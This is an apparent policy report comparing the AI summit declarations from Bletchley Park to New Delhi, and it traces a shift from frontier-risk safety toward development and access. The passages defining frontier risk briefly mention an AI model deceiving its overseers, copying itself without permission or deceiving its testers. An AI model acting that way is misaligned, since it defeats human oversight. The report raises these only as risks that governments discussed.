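# The New Delhi AI summit's shift from safety to development

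## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments, AI companies and researchers have met at international summits roughly once a year since 2023 to discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on the dangers of AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026; full text posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade) covers access to AI, skills, science, energy use and economic growth, and does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

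China, the United Kingdom and the United States signed both the Bletchley Park and New Delhi texts, so a change in attendance does not fully explain the shift from safety to development. Both texts address both subjects, but in very different proportions. The Bletchley Park text discusses closing the development gap as well as the risk of catastrophe, and the New Delhi text includes a short passage on "secure and trusted AI".

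### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, can do many kinds of task. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model at the frontier in 2023 may be well behind it three years later. They also included some narrow systems, built for one purpose, if those could do comparable harm.

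Frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Ministers gave two examples at the second summit, in Seoul, whose texts the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might give real help to a non-state group that wants chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving the people in charge of it or copying itself without permission. The summits have also discussed other harms from AI from the start, such as bias in hiring software and job losses to automation, but these are not frontier risks in this sense. Frontier-risk diplomacy covers the talks and agreements through which governments try to reduce frontier risk.

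An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff look for capabilities that could threaten national security or the public, ideally before a company releases the model, and research better ways to test. No government had one before November 2023.

### What a non-binding declaration does

None of the summit declarations is a treaty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, has been trying to define such texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional definition, which is a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The EU has treated the two most recent summit texts as non-binding. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement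 of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and the Austrian Parliament's record of the New Delhi file, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), uses the same label.

A government that endorses a summit declaration therefore supports it publicly but takes on no legal duty to follow it. The words "as such" are a qualification, however. Fife explained that a non-binding agreement may still have legal relevance, for example when lawyers later interpret a treaty on the same subject, and that it can bind a participant under that participant's domestic law.

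AI declarations have mattered more for their practical effects than their legal ones. Governments can use a declaration to agree on a shared vocabulary and give officials a mandate to start work. In the Bletchley Declaration, they backed a common research effort on frontier safety, and institutions followed. In the New Delhi declaration, they mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guidelines. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported, fairly, that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. Because both declarations were non-binding, it is more useful to compare the tasks that governments gave themselves in each.

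### Four summits, and a fifth in Geneva

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was small, with about 150 people attending, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Its main outcome was the Bletchley Declaration, and a smaller group also agreed on a plan for testing new models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, has attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar (2026), *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, he remembered the mood as hopeful, with worry that the technology might help people build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

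South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers met on the second day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Sixteen companies also made voluntary pledges on severe risk in the summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The agenda began to widen at the Seoul summit, earlier than is usually said. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host has put the word "safety" in the title. The leaders in Seoul named safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, and their ministers gave each its own part of their statement. Safety still came first, and they covered it in more technical detail than governments had at Bletchley Park.

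France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Fifty-eight countries endorsed the summit's main product, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A week earlier, the Council of the European Union had noted that the scope would be broader than at the first two summits and listed five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risk, originally the reason for the meeting, was now part of one of these topics.

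India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports about 600,000 attendees, 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors. The main outcome was the New Delhi Declaration, which gained supporters after the event. Daily Sabah reported 86 countries and two international organisations at the close, the embassy's copy lists 87 countries, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92. Thirteen companies also signed separate voluntary commitments on usage data and on testing across languages.

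The attendance figures of 150 and 600,000 measure different things. Most of the crowd in New Delhi must have been visitors to the exhibition and the public sessions, so the larger figure is evidence of public interest and of India's ambition for the event, but not much evidence about the diplomacy. Still, the crowd affected what people talked about. Cuéllar recalled conversations about crop yields, public services and jobs, and he argued that these did not dilute the safety agenda, because the rest of the world has to be able to take part in it. He also thinks that governments still do not take loss of control seriously enough. Since he holds both views, a mention of development should not automatically be read as opposition to safety.

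Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Office of Communications gave two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

### What Bletchley Park and Seoul set up

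Later hosts inherited three pieces of machinery from the first two summits, and all three were about frontier risk.

Government testing of models came first. On the second day at Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government set out the terms in *Safety Testing* (2023). Models should be tested before and after release, mainly for dangers to national security and public safety. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated models developed in their own countries and, where they safely could, would share the results with countries where the models would be used. The UK government presented this as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models were safe. But governments would invest in testing "depending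 on their circumstances", and nobody specified what should happen if a model did badly.

Far fewer countries joined the testing plan than signed the Bletchley Declaration. China signed the declaration but did not join the plan, and neither did India. The ten countries that joined, along with the EU, later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. India signed only the ministers' statement there, and China signed neither. So the most practical part of frontier-risk diplomacy was limited from the beginning to a group of mostly rich countries. France belonged to that group when it took over the summits, but India did not, which was reason enough to expect a different agenda in New Delhi, whatever anyone there thought about the risks.

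The United Kingdom launched the world's first AI Safety Institute at the summit to carry out the tests, with £100 million of initial funding. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The United States, Japan and Singapore had their own institutes by the Seoul summit, where the ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes in an international network. According to the UK government's press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members would share information about models and their limits, monitor harms and incidents, and make their technical methods compatible. The British and American institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

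The last thing carried over from the earlier summits was a scientific report. Governments at Bletchley Park could not agree on which risks deserved priority, partly because they had no common account of the evidence. The UK therefore commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a group of academics who would write one, with advice from a panel of experts from the participating countries. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

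An institute can go on testing models, and Bengio's group can go on writing, even if heads of government discuss agriculture and leave both bodies out of a summit declaration. This makes the omissions from the New Delhi text harder to interpret. They could mean that governments had lost interest in frontier risk, or that they had come to deal with it elsewhere.

The first two summits also left unfinished business, which may be the better yardstick for judging what came later. The UK chair recorded several bolder ideas that participants had raised and wanted to revisit in Korea and France. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should test models during training. In Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would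 count as severe unless someone took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Had the summits kept their original focus on safety, the 2025 and 2026 meetings would have debated those proposals.

### Evidence for a change of agenda

No single document is enough to establish how far the agenda moved or how the shift affected frontier-risk diplomacy. Several kinds of evidence are relevant, each useful for different purposes.

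- Official plans and programmes reveal what a host wanted people to discuss before the bargaining began. The UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of the first day at Bletchley Park, opens with a roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI. A programme is weak evidence of what anyone agreed.
- Declaration texts allow the most direct comparison, since there is one from every summit. But each contains only what all its supporters could accept, and a missing word may be the price of a signature.
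- Speeches, signatures and accounts of the drafting help to separate one government's position from another's. They need care, because two governments can refuse the same text for opposite reasons.
- Company pledges show what hosts asked of developers and what developers were willing to give. Whether the companies kept their word is a separate matter.
- Field trials of AI in areas such as health and education cannot show that an agenda changed. They can show whether the newer agenda rests on real benefits.
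- Expert reports and surveys help to test an obvious defence of the shift, that the dangers had turned out smaller than people feared in 2023 or that most of the world cared more about access.
- The record of events up to December 2026, at the United Nations, between the United States and China and inside national testing bodies, is the best evidence on whether frontier-risk diplomacy shrank or moved to other rooms. It is poor evidence of cause, since a great deal besides the summit happened in those months.

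## India's official plans and the summit programme

India made many of its changes to the agenda in the year between the Paris summit and its own. A host chooses the summit's title, working groups, chairs and timetable, and can do most of this before diplomats start negotiating a declaration.

### The word "impact" and the 2025 consultation

In Paris in February 2025, Modi announced the summit. By June, its organisers were promising a "strategic shift, from action to measurable impact" in MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), a request for ideas on the Indian government's citizen-engagement website. France had used the word "action" for its own summit, so India was distinguishing its summit from the one in Paris more than from the one at Bletchley Park.

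In *About the Summit*, IndiaAI, the government body that prepared the summit for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, listed earlier international texts and concluded that "a fundamental gap persists between global aspirations and the reality on the ground". It meant that a few countries and companies held most of the world's AI resources. Someone concerned mainly with frontier risk could have made the same complaint about the risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul. IndiaAI also listed disruption to jobs, bias and rising energy use as problems that AI was causing, but did not include weapons or loss of human control.

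The consultation ran from 6 to 30 June 2025. The ministry invited citizens, students, researchers, startups and civil society groups to help shape the summit's themes and results, and the website shows 645 submissions. One person wanted more on skills, startups and the use of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education. Another sent a paragraph in Hindi, evidently copied whole from a chatbot, that ends with an offer to customise or expand the text. The replies probably changed little, because the ministry had already promised "inclusive growth, social development, and a healthier planet" in its invitation, and India adopted three very similar themes. The consultation is therefore weak evidence of what the Indian public wanted, though it is good evidence of what the organisers wanted to talk about.

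### Three sutras and seven chakras

India called its three guiding themes, People, Planet and Progress, sutras. In Indian tradition a sutra is a short saying that condenses wisdom, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank in New Delhi. The People sutra was about human dignity, cultural diversity and inclusion. Planet covered the resources that AI consumes and its use in protecting the climate. Progress meant wider access to AI resources and more use of AI in health, education, government and farming. IndiaAI mentioned safety once in its account of the three, under People, as something to uphold while advancing "people-first development".

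Seven working groups did the practical work, each covering a subject area called a chakra, after the energy centres of the body. Each group had an Indian chair and at least one foreign government as co-chair, and its discussions were supposed to inform the leaders' declaration.

| Chakra | Indian chair | Co-chairs include |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Philippines, Rwanda |
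| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Secretary, Department for Empowerment of Persons with Disabilities | Switzerland, Nigeria |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Head of data science and AI, Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras | Brazil, Japan |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Secretary, Ministry of Power | France |
| Science | Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore |
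| Democratizing AI Resources | Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia |

The secretary of India's power ministry, its most senior civil servant, chaired the group on efficiency when it discussed the electricity that AI uses. Choices like this probably change an agenda more than a slogan does, because they assign each subject to people who already have programmes to run.

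MP-IDSA's list of foreign co-chairs was a fairly even mix of developing and rich countries. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, are not on it, and neither is the United Kingdom.

### The Safe and Trusted AI group

One of the summit's seven working groups covered safety. IndiaAI gave it the task of "empowering all nations to participate meaningfully in AI oversight" while supporting innovation. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) described the task more practically as turning global principles for responsible AI into safety and governance frameworks that work across borders. The bureau expected India to gain stronger domestic governance, safer use of AI on public platforms and more public trust.

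Most countries cannot check the AI systems they import, a real safety problem that predates the summit. The testing plan from Bletchley Park included only ten countries and the EU, and it addressed a different problem. Neither IndiaAI nor the press office mentioned testing frontier models before release or deciding when a model's risks are severe.

Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the group, described its work in Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, an interview for the think tank Carnegie India. Only governments and international organisations took part. He had expected Brazil and Japan to take different positions, but both agreed with India from the first day that regulation should not stifle AI adoption. Brazil was also trying to broaden the safety debate to include development and sovereignty, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026*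 (2026), a presentation by the Brazilian civil society group Data Privacy Brasil.

The group produced a guidance note on AI governance and a proposal for a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools that some documents call the AI Safety Commons. The guidance note sets out the issues a national AI policy should cover and leaves the answers to each country. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, about a quarter as many as endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Ravindran thought almost none of them would have supported a more prescriptive text. India and Japan have since highlighted the note's principles in a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

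### India's reasons

Indian officials gave four main reasons for their agenda, and they gave them openly and often.

The first was access to AI infrastructure. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, argued that countries with fair access could build tools for their own circumstances, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to drive AI adoption*. He also named concentration, alongside misuse, as a danger in itself.

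The Press Information Bureau listed many uses for AI in public services, including reading scans for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce, warning farmers about pests and translating court judgments. India has 22 official languages, and IndiaAI expected multilingual AI to bring services to people whom earlier technology had left out. It hoped that developing countries could "leapfrog" some of the usual stages of development.

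India also wanted to "amplify the voice of the Global South". It had a fair case, since the first three hosts were rich countries and the most practical safety work had stayed within a small group of governments.

Ravindran explained why India gave frontier risk lower priority. He argued that existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, is "fine as a topic" for people who do not need AI for basic services. He said it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South with talk of a "0.0001 percent existential risk".

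He was making two arguments. The first is persuasive. A host that wants dozens of poorer countries to take part should start with something they need. The second is about how large the danger is, and he gave a number for it without any support. The number was probably a figure of speech, but the argument depends on it, because a government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred would not see the order of topics as a question of tact.

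Ravindran gave the interview four months after the summit, and his account of those months complicates his case. He agreed that models able to find and exploit software flaws by themselves had surprised people. India had to rely on foreign models to defend its systems against such attacks, and he said that two countries controlled the most capable ones. On his account, India needs access to frontier AI partly to protect itself from the risks that frontier AI creates.

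Indian analysts at MP-IDSA also warned that rules about "safe" and "responsible" AI could become a way to deny developing countries the most advanced systems, a concern that officials left out of their plans for the summit. MP-IDSA wanted clear and transparent standards so that nobody could use a vague definition of "unsafe" to keep others out. Someone who shares this concern has reason to be wary of the Bletchley Park agenda even if they fully accept its account of the risks.

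### The same priorities at home

The summit plans closely followed India's domestic policy. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees to pay for computing power, datasets, Indian models, training and applications in the public interest. In Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans*, the economist Ravindran AM said the official approach began with use instead of fear. According to another paper from the Press Information Bureau, the mission had put more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, into a subsidised national facility. The bureau also explained how the work on six of the seven chakras would benefit India.

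India's AI Governance Guidelines, which have seven sutras of their own, are the closest link between the country's official plans and the summit programme. MP-IDSA called them a "soft-touch" approach, meant to manage risks without burdening companies or slowing innovation. Balaraman Ravindran led the committee that drafted them and then chaired the summit's safety group. He said the group's first draft borrowed principles from the guidelines, but that members then discussed specific issues and did not simply copy them. The guidelines already treated "enablement", such as providing computing power and training people, as part of governance, and the safety group's text does too.

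The IndiaAI Safety Institute, a virtual network of cells with separate tasks, had little visible part in the plans. Before the summit, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, described it as "notably absent so far" from the agenda. The research that India funds under the heading of safe and trusted AI is broader than frontier testing. MP-IDSA expected 13 such projects at the summit, including work at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of faulty or harmful training data from a model without fully retraining it.

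The Atlantic Council analyst's more basic objection was that safety should not be just one of the seven chakras, because the other six depend on it. A model that deceives its testers, for example, could also fail in a hospital or a welfare office.

### Five days in New Delhi, then six

IndiaAI's *Agenda* set out a programme for 16 to 20 February 2026, with a different focus each day. The expo opened on Monday, along with the first panels and keynotes. On Tuesday the organisers released casebooks on AI in health, energy, education, agriculture, gender empowerment and disability. Wednesday was for the research symposium and industry sessions, where companies presented products they could deploy.

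On Thursday, Modi formally opened the summit, national leaders spoke in a plenary, and company heads met investors and policymakers at the CEO roundtable to discuss priorities, investment and responsible AI. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, held a council meeting on Friday, and the organisers planned to have leaders adopt the declaration that day. They later added Saturday to the programme to ease crowding.

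The summit still addressed safety, and Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report there. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by participants from the US think tank, reports that several groups discussed how to evaluate models that are too capable for existing tests. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* announced a planned UN session on scientific evidence and safe AI.

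### How much of the programme was about safety?

There is no official breakdown of the sessions by topic, but the NanoBits newsletter's *IndiaAI Impact Summit* (2026) used AI tools to sort 529 livestreamed sessions into 14 categories. The largest was society and social good, with 124 sessions (23%). AI governance and policy had 92 (17%), and education and skills had 57 (11%).

The 17% is best read as a rough upper limit for frontier risk, because the governance category also included professional certification, public audits, legal liability and national control of computing power. Its three most-watched sessions were about quality standards, sovereign infrastructure and auditing public bodies. The editor noticed little on biosecurity, even though one of the fears behind the first summit was that AI could help people make biological weapons. Some safety talks, such as the symposium keynote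 with Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, may have been counted in other categories. Even so, probably far less than 17% of the public sessions were about frontier risk.

Ravindran gave a much higher figure, estimating that more than 60% of events and discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's written summary of the interview lists "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration" instead, which omits access and makes the claim sound stronger than it was. The three largest categories in the NanoBits count add up to only 52% of the sessions, so reaching 60% requires counting most of what happened in New Delhi as safety.

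Both estimates are also limited as evidence of India's priorities, because the organisers received more than 700 session proposals and the mix partly reflects who applied. The livestreams left out private meetings, where governments may well have discussed subjects they avoided on stage. The number of sessions is a poor guide to results, because a single working group on safety produced a text that 22 governments endorsed. India's direct choices of the seven chakras, the casebook subjects and Thursday's guest list are better evidence of its priorities, and none of them gave frontier risk a place of its own.

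### 300,000 or 600,000 visitors

The Brookings participants wrote in March that India had opened the summit to 300,000 people. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), which Brookings published three weeks later, gives a figure of 600,000.

The attendance figures differ mostly because they were given at different times. Partway through the week, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 300,000 people had registered and nearly 250,000 had toured the exhibition, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (2026). News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026) reported that by Friday evening he was citing more than 500,000 visitors. The government's final figure for all six days was about 600,000 attendees (Digital India, 2026).

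The attendance figures also count different things. Some count registrations, which don't all lead to visits. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026), an article in the magazine of IIT Madras, reports more than 500,000 "footfalls", and a student who came on three days could be counted three times. The number of different people who attended may therefore be well below 600,000, though it was still far higher than at any earlier summit.

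### A trade fair?

The Brookings participants described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The description suits the expo, which covered more than 70,000 square metres and was called "business-focused" by the Press Information Bureau itself. Upadhyay (2026), in *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026*, reported that the expo earned 670 million rupees, based on the government's reply to a right-to-information request.

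The more serious criticism concerned who had influence. On the eve of the summit, Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, examined the schedule of 793 public events. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) reported that government bodies helped to organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Company heads had a roundtable and a place near the leaders, while labour leaders and human rights groups had nothing comparable. In what he called a rough keyword search, Gupta found that terms such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level sessions.

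Those who attended had similar complaints. Alanoca and Okolo reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, thought the organisers had kept civil society out of the main discussions on the Thursday, when the technology executives were there. Nelson spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, held in a distant room as the last session of the last day. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) described the summits as places where "industry and government deepen their alliances", and called for binding rules. The US-based AI Now Institute had asked beforehand whether groups like itself should take part at all. In *Reframing Impact*, it complained of "box-checking" consultation.

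These critics wanted more about surveillance, discrimination and corporate power, which the first summit, at Bletchley Park, had not made central either. Most were not asking India to return to that summit's agenda. Their dissatisfaction is evidence of who lacked influence in New Delhi and should not count as support for more talks on frontier risk.

Krishnan replied that the organisers had deliberately opened the event to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The first summit had been closed to the public, and Nelson herself praised India for ending the invitation-only format. Some people thought the summit was too open. A communications executive complained in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that free entry had brought in visitors wearing pyjamas.

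But Krishnan was answering a different complaint. The public could see the exhibition, attend panels and hear famous researchers, which earlier summits had not offered on a similar scale. The organisers closed the venue to the public on the Thursday, when the leaders and chief executives met. Civil society groups and safety researchers increasingly held their own events alongside the summit, and Alanoca and Okolo observed that these were becoming regular institutions in their own right.

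## What the four declarations say

India alone chose its summit's subjects and chairs, but dozens of other governments had to agree to the wording of the declaration. The four summits' declarations are each between about 700 and 1,100 words long, and each describes the problem and what governments intend to do about it. Seoul is harder to compare because its leaders' declaration has a technical annex and its ministers issued a longer statement of their own. Comparisons often use only the leaders' text, which makes the Seoul summit look less concerned with risk than it was.

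### Four accounts of the problem

The governments at Bletchley Park wrote in their declaration, which the UK government published, that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They worried that people might misuse a model, or that a model might not do what its makers intended. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought frontier AI could also make disinformation worse. They also listed more ordinary problems, including bias, privacy and deceptive content, and called all of them "critically important".

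The leaders in Seoul were more interested in coordination. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they wanted national rules on AI to work together, and they referred to a "broad range of risks" without listing any. Their ministers were far more specific. They described how a model might help with weapons or escape human oversight, and suggested judging models by their capabilities and tendencies, how well their safeguards withstand attack, and where people would use them. The Australian government's copy has all the Seoul texts on one page, so readers can easily compare them.

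The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), shifted the focus to inequality. It covers digital divides, market concentration, working conditions and AI's energy use. The word "risks" appears once, referring to the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI, excluding military ones, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

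In New Delhi, governments treated the problem as too few people having AI. According to the official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they believed that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The obstacles they listed were poor connectivity, high cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of research infrastructure. The only drawback of AI itself that they named was its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. They supported retraining workers for an "AI driven economy" but did not mention possible job losses.

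The New Delhi declaration therefore omits much more than frontier risk. It also leaves out bias, privacy, disinformation and human rights, all of which governments had named at Bletchley Park. Some news coverage obscured this. An Agence France-Presse report, in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), described the declaration as cautious about safety risks. It gave misinformation, surveillance and dangerous new germs as examples, but the declaration mentions none of them.

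### What governments undertook to do

Diplomats use "resolve" to express a firm intention, "strive" to promise effort, and "recognize" only to accept that something is true or important. The table gives each declaration's main undertaking on the dangers of AI and on spreading its benefits.

| Text | On the dangers of AI | On spreading its benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks | "welcome" policies that help developing countries build capacity |
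| Seoul leaders, 2024 | "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" | "call for" cooperation to bridge digital divides, among other goals |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "plan to" identify thresholds for severe risk | "are committed to" promoting AI education |
| Paris, 2025 | "will keep addressing" risks to information integrity | "have launched" a platform for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" | "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI |

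In the Bletchley Declaration, governments used "resolve" four times and set themselves two tasks: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and developing policies in their own countries to match, including tools for safety testing. They also made action on frontier risks optional by resolving to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on them. The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total.

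However strong its verb, a commitment also needs a definite task. The ministers in Seoul only "plan" to identify risk thresholds, which sounds weaker than "resolve", but they named the task and wanted proposals ready before the next summit, so anyone could later check whether they had done it. By that measure, the Seoul ministers' statement is the most demanding of these texts on frontier risk.

Participants in Paris were most specific about topics other than safety. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, had founded the public-interest platform to support work on data, computing power, model development and audits. Participants also planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs and, with the International Energy Agency, an observatory on AI's energy use. On safety, they mostly commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made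 there.

The New Delhi text is weaker than the Paris one in both columns of the table. In it, governments made two promises of their own: they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". They shifted their attention from safety to development, but committed themselves to very little on either.

### Recounting the words

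Word counts are a popular way to show the shift. The exact phrase "AI safety" appears 4 times in the Bletchley Park declaration, 7 times in Seoul's, twice in Paris's and never in New Delhi's. Singh and colleagues include a table that lists 15, 14, 6 and 0 references to "AI safety" in the same declarations. The direction is right, but the first three figures are not counts of that phrase.

The published figures fit a search for the letters "safe", which also finds "safety" and "safeguards". That search gives 15 for Bletchley Park, 13 for the Seoul leaders' declaration (14 with the "safe" in its title), and 6 for Paris. The mistake affects the ranking, because Bletchley Park is slightly ahead of Seoul in a search for "safe" but well behind it in a count of the phrase "AI safety".

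The texts also differ in length, so rates are fairer than totals. "Risk" appears 18 times in the roughly 1,135 words of the Bletchley Declaration, or 15.9 times per 1,000 words. The table below gives each count with its rate per 1,000 words in brackets. It leaves out titles and lists of countries, includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", and does not count "inclusivity" as "inclusive".

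| Word or phrase | Bletchley Park (about 1,135 words) | Seoul leaders (about 682) | Paris (about 796) | New Delhi (about 916) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 4 (3.5) | 7 (10.3) | 2 (2.5) | 0 |
| safety | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| inclusive | 6 (5.3) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| development | 5 (4.4) | 7 (10.3) | 8 (10.1) | 11 (12.0) |
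| voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (10.9) |

"Frontier" had already disappeared by the Paris declaration and "risk" almost had, so there was little of either left to remove in New Delhi. "Safety" fell in two steps of similar size, from 11.7 uses per 1,000 words in Seoul to 5.0 in Paris and zero in New Delhi. The Paris figure slightly overstates the emphasis on safety, because two of the four uses are in the sentence that commends the earlier summits.

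The rate of "risk" falls sharply between Bletchley Park and Seoul mostly because the table uses the Seoul leaders' declaration, not the ministers' statement from the following day, which uses the word more than 20 times. The texts are also so short that a single sentence can noticeably change the figures. One more "risk" in the leaders' declaration would have raised its rate by about 1.5.

"Development" is the least reliable word on the list, because it can mean the development of countries or the building of something. The Bletchley Park declaration uses it five times, four of them about countries, as in "sustainable development" and "the development gap". The New Delhi declaration uses it 11 times, but only once clearly in that sense, in the phrase "economic and social development". Most of the other uses are about research, workforce training or building AI systems. Counting only the uses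 about countries would wrongly suggest that the Bletchley Park summit was more interested in the development of poor countries.

"Adoption" is a better marker of the new agenda. The New Delhi declaration mentions the adoption of AI or its uses five times. The word appears only once in the three earlier declarations, in the Seoul declaration, where it refers to the adoption of a UN resolution.

A declaration can cover a topic without using the usual word for it, as the zero for "inclusive" shows. Singh and colleagues describe the New Delhi text as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but neither "inclusive" nor "ethical" appears in it. Inclusion was still the subject of a whole working group, and the declaration covers it in other words, such as "democratizing" and "access". The declaration may also cover safety in other words, which can only be checked by reading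 it more closely.

### Inside the "Secure and Trusted AI" passage

The passage on security takes up about 100 of the declaration's 916 words, roughly an even share for one of its seven subjects. It opens with the claim that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most benefit from the technology. A robust system is one that keeps working when conditions are unusual or someone attacks it. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* reported that dozens of countries had called for such AI, though the quoted sentence contains no request for anyone to act.

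Leaders in Seoul wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the Paris statement used the same three words in the same order. The New Delhi declaration dropped "safe" and added "robust" to the end of the list.

The next sentence closely resembles one from 2023, when governments at Bletchley Park affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The resemblance may be chance, since diplomats reuse phrases, but comparing the two sentences shows how much had changed. The New Delhi sentence refers to "security aspects" instead of "risks", omits actions to address them, and calls deeper understanding "important" rather than "especially urgent".

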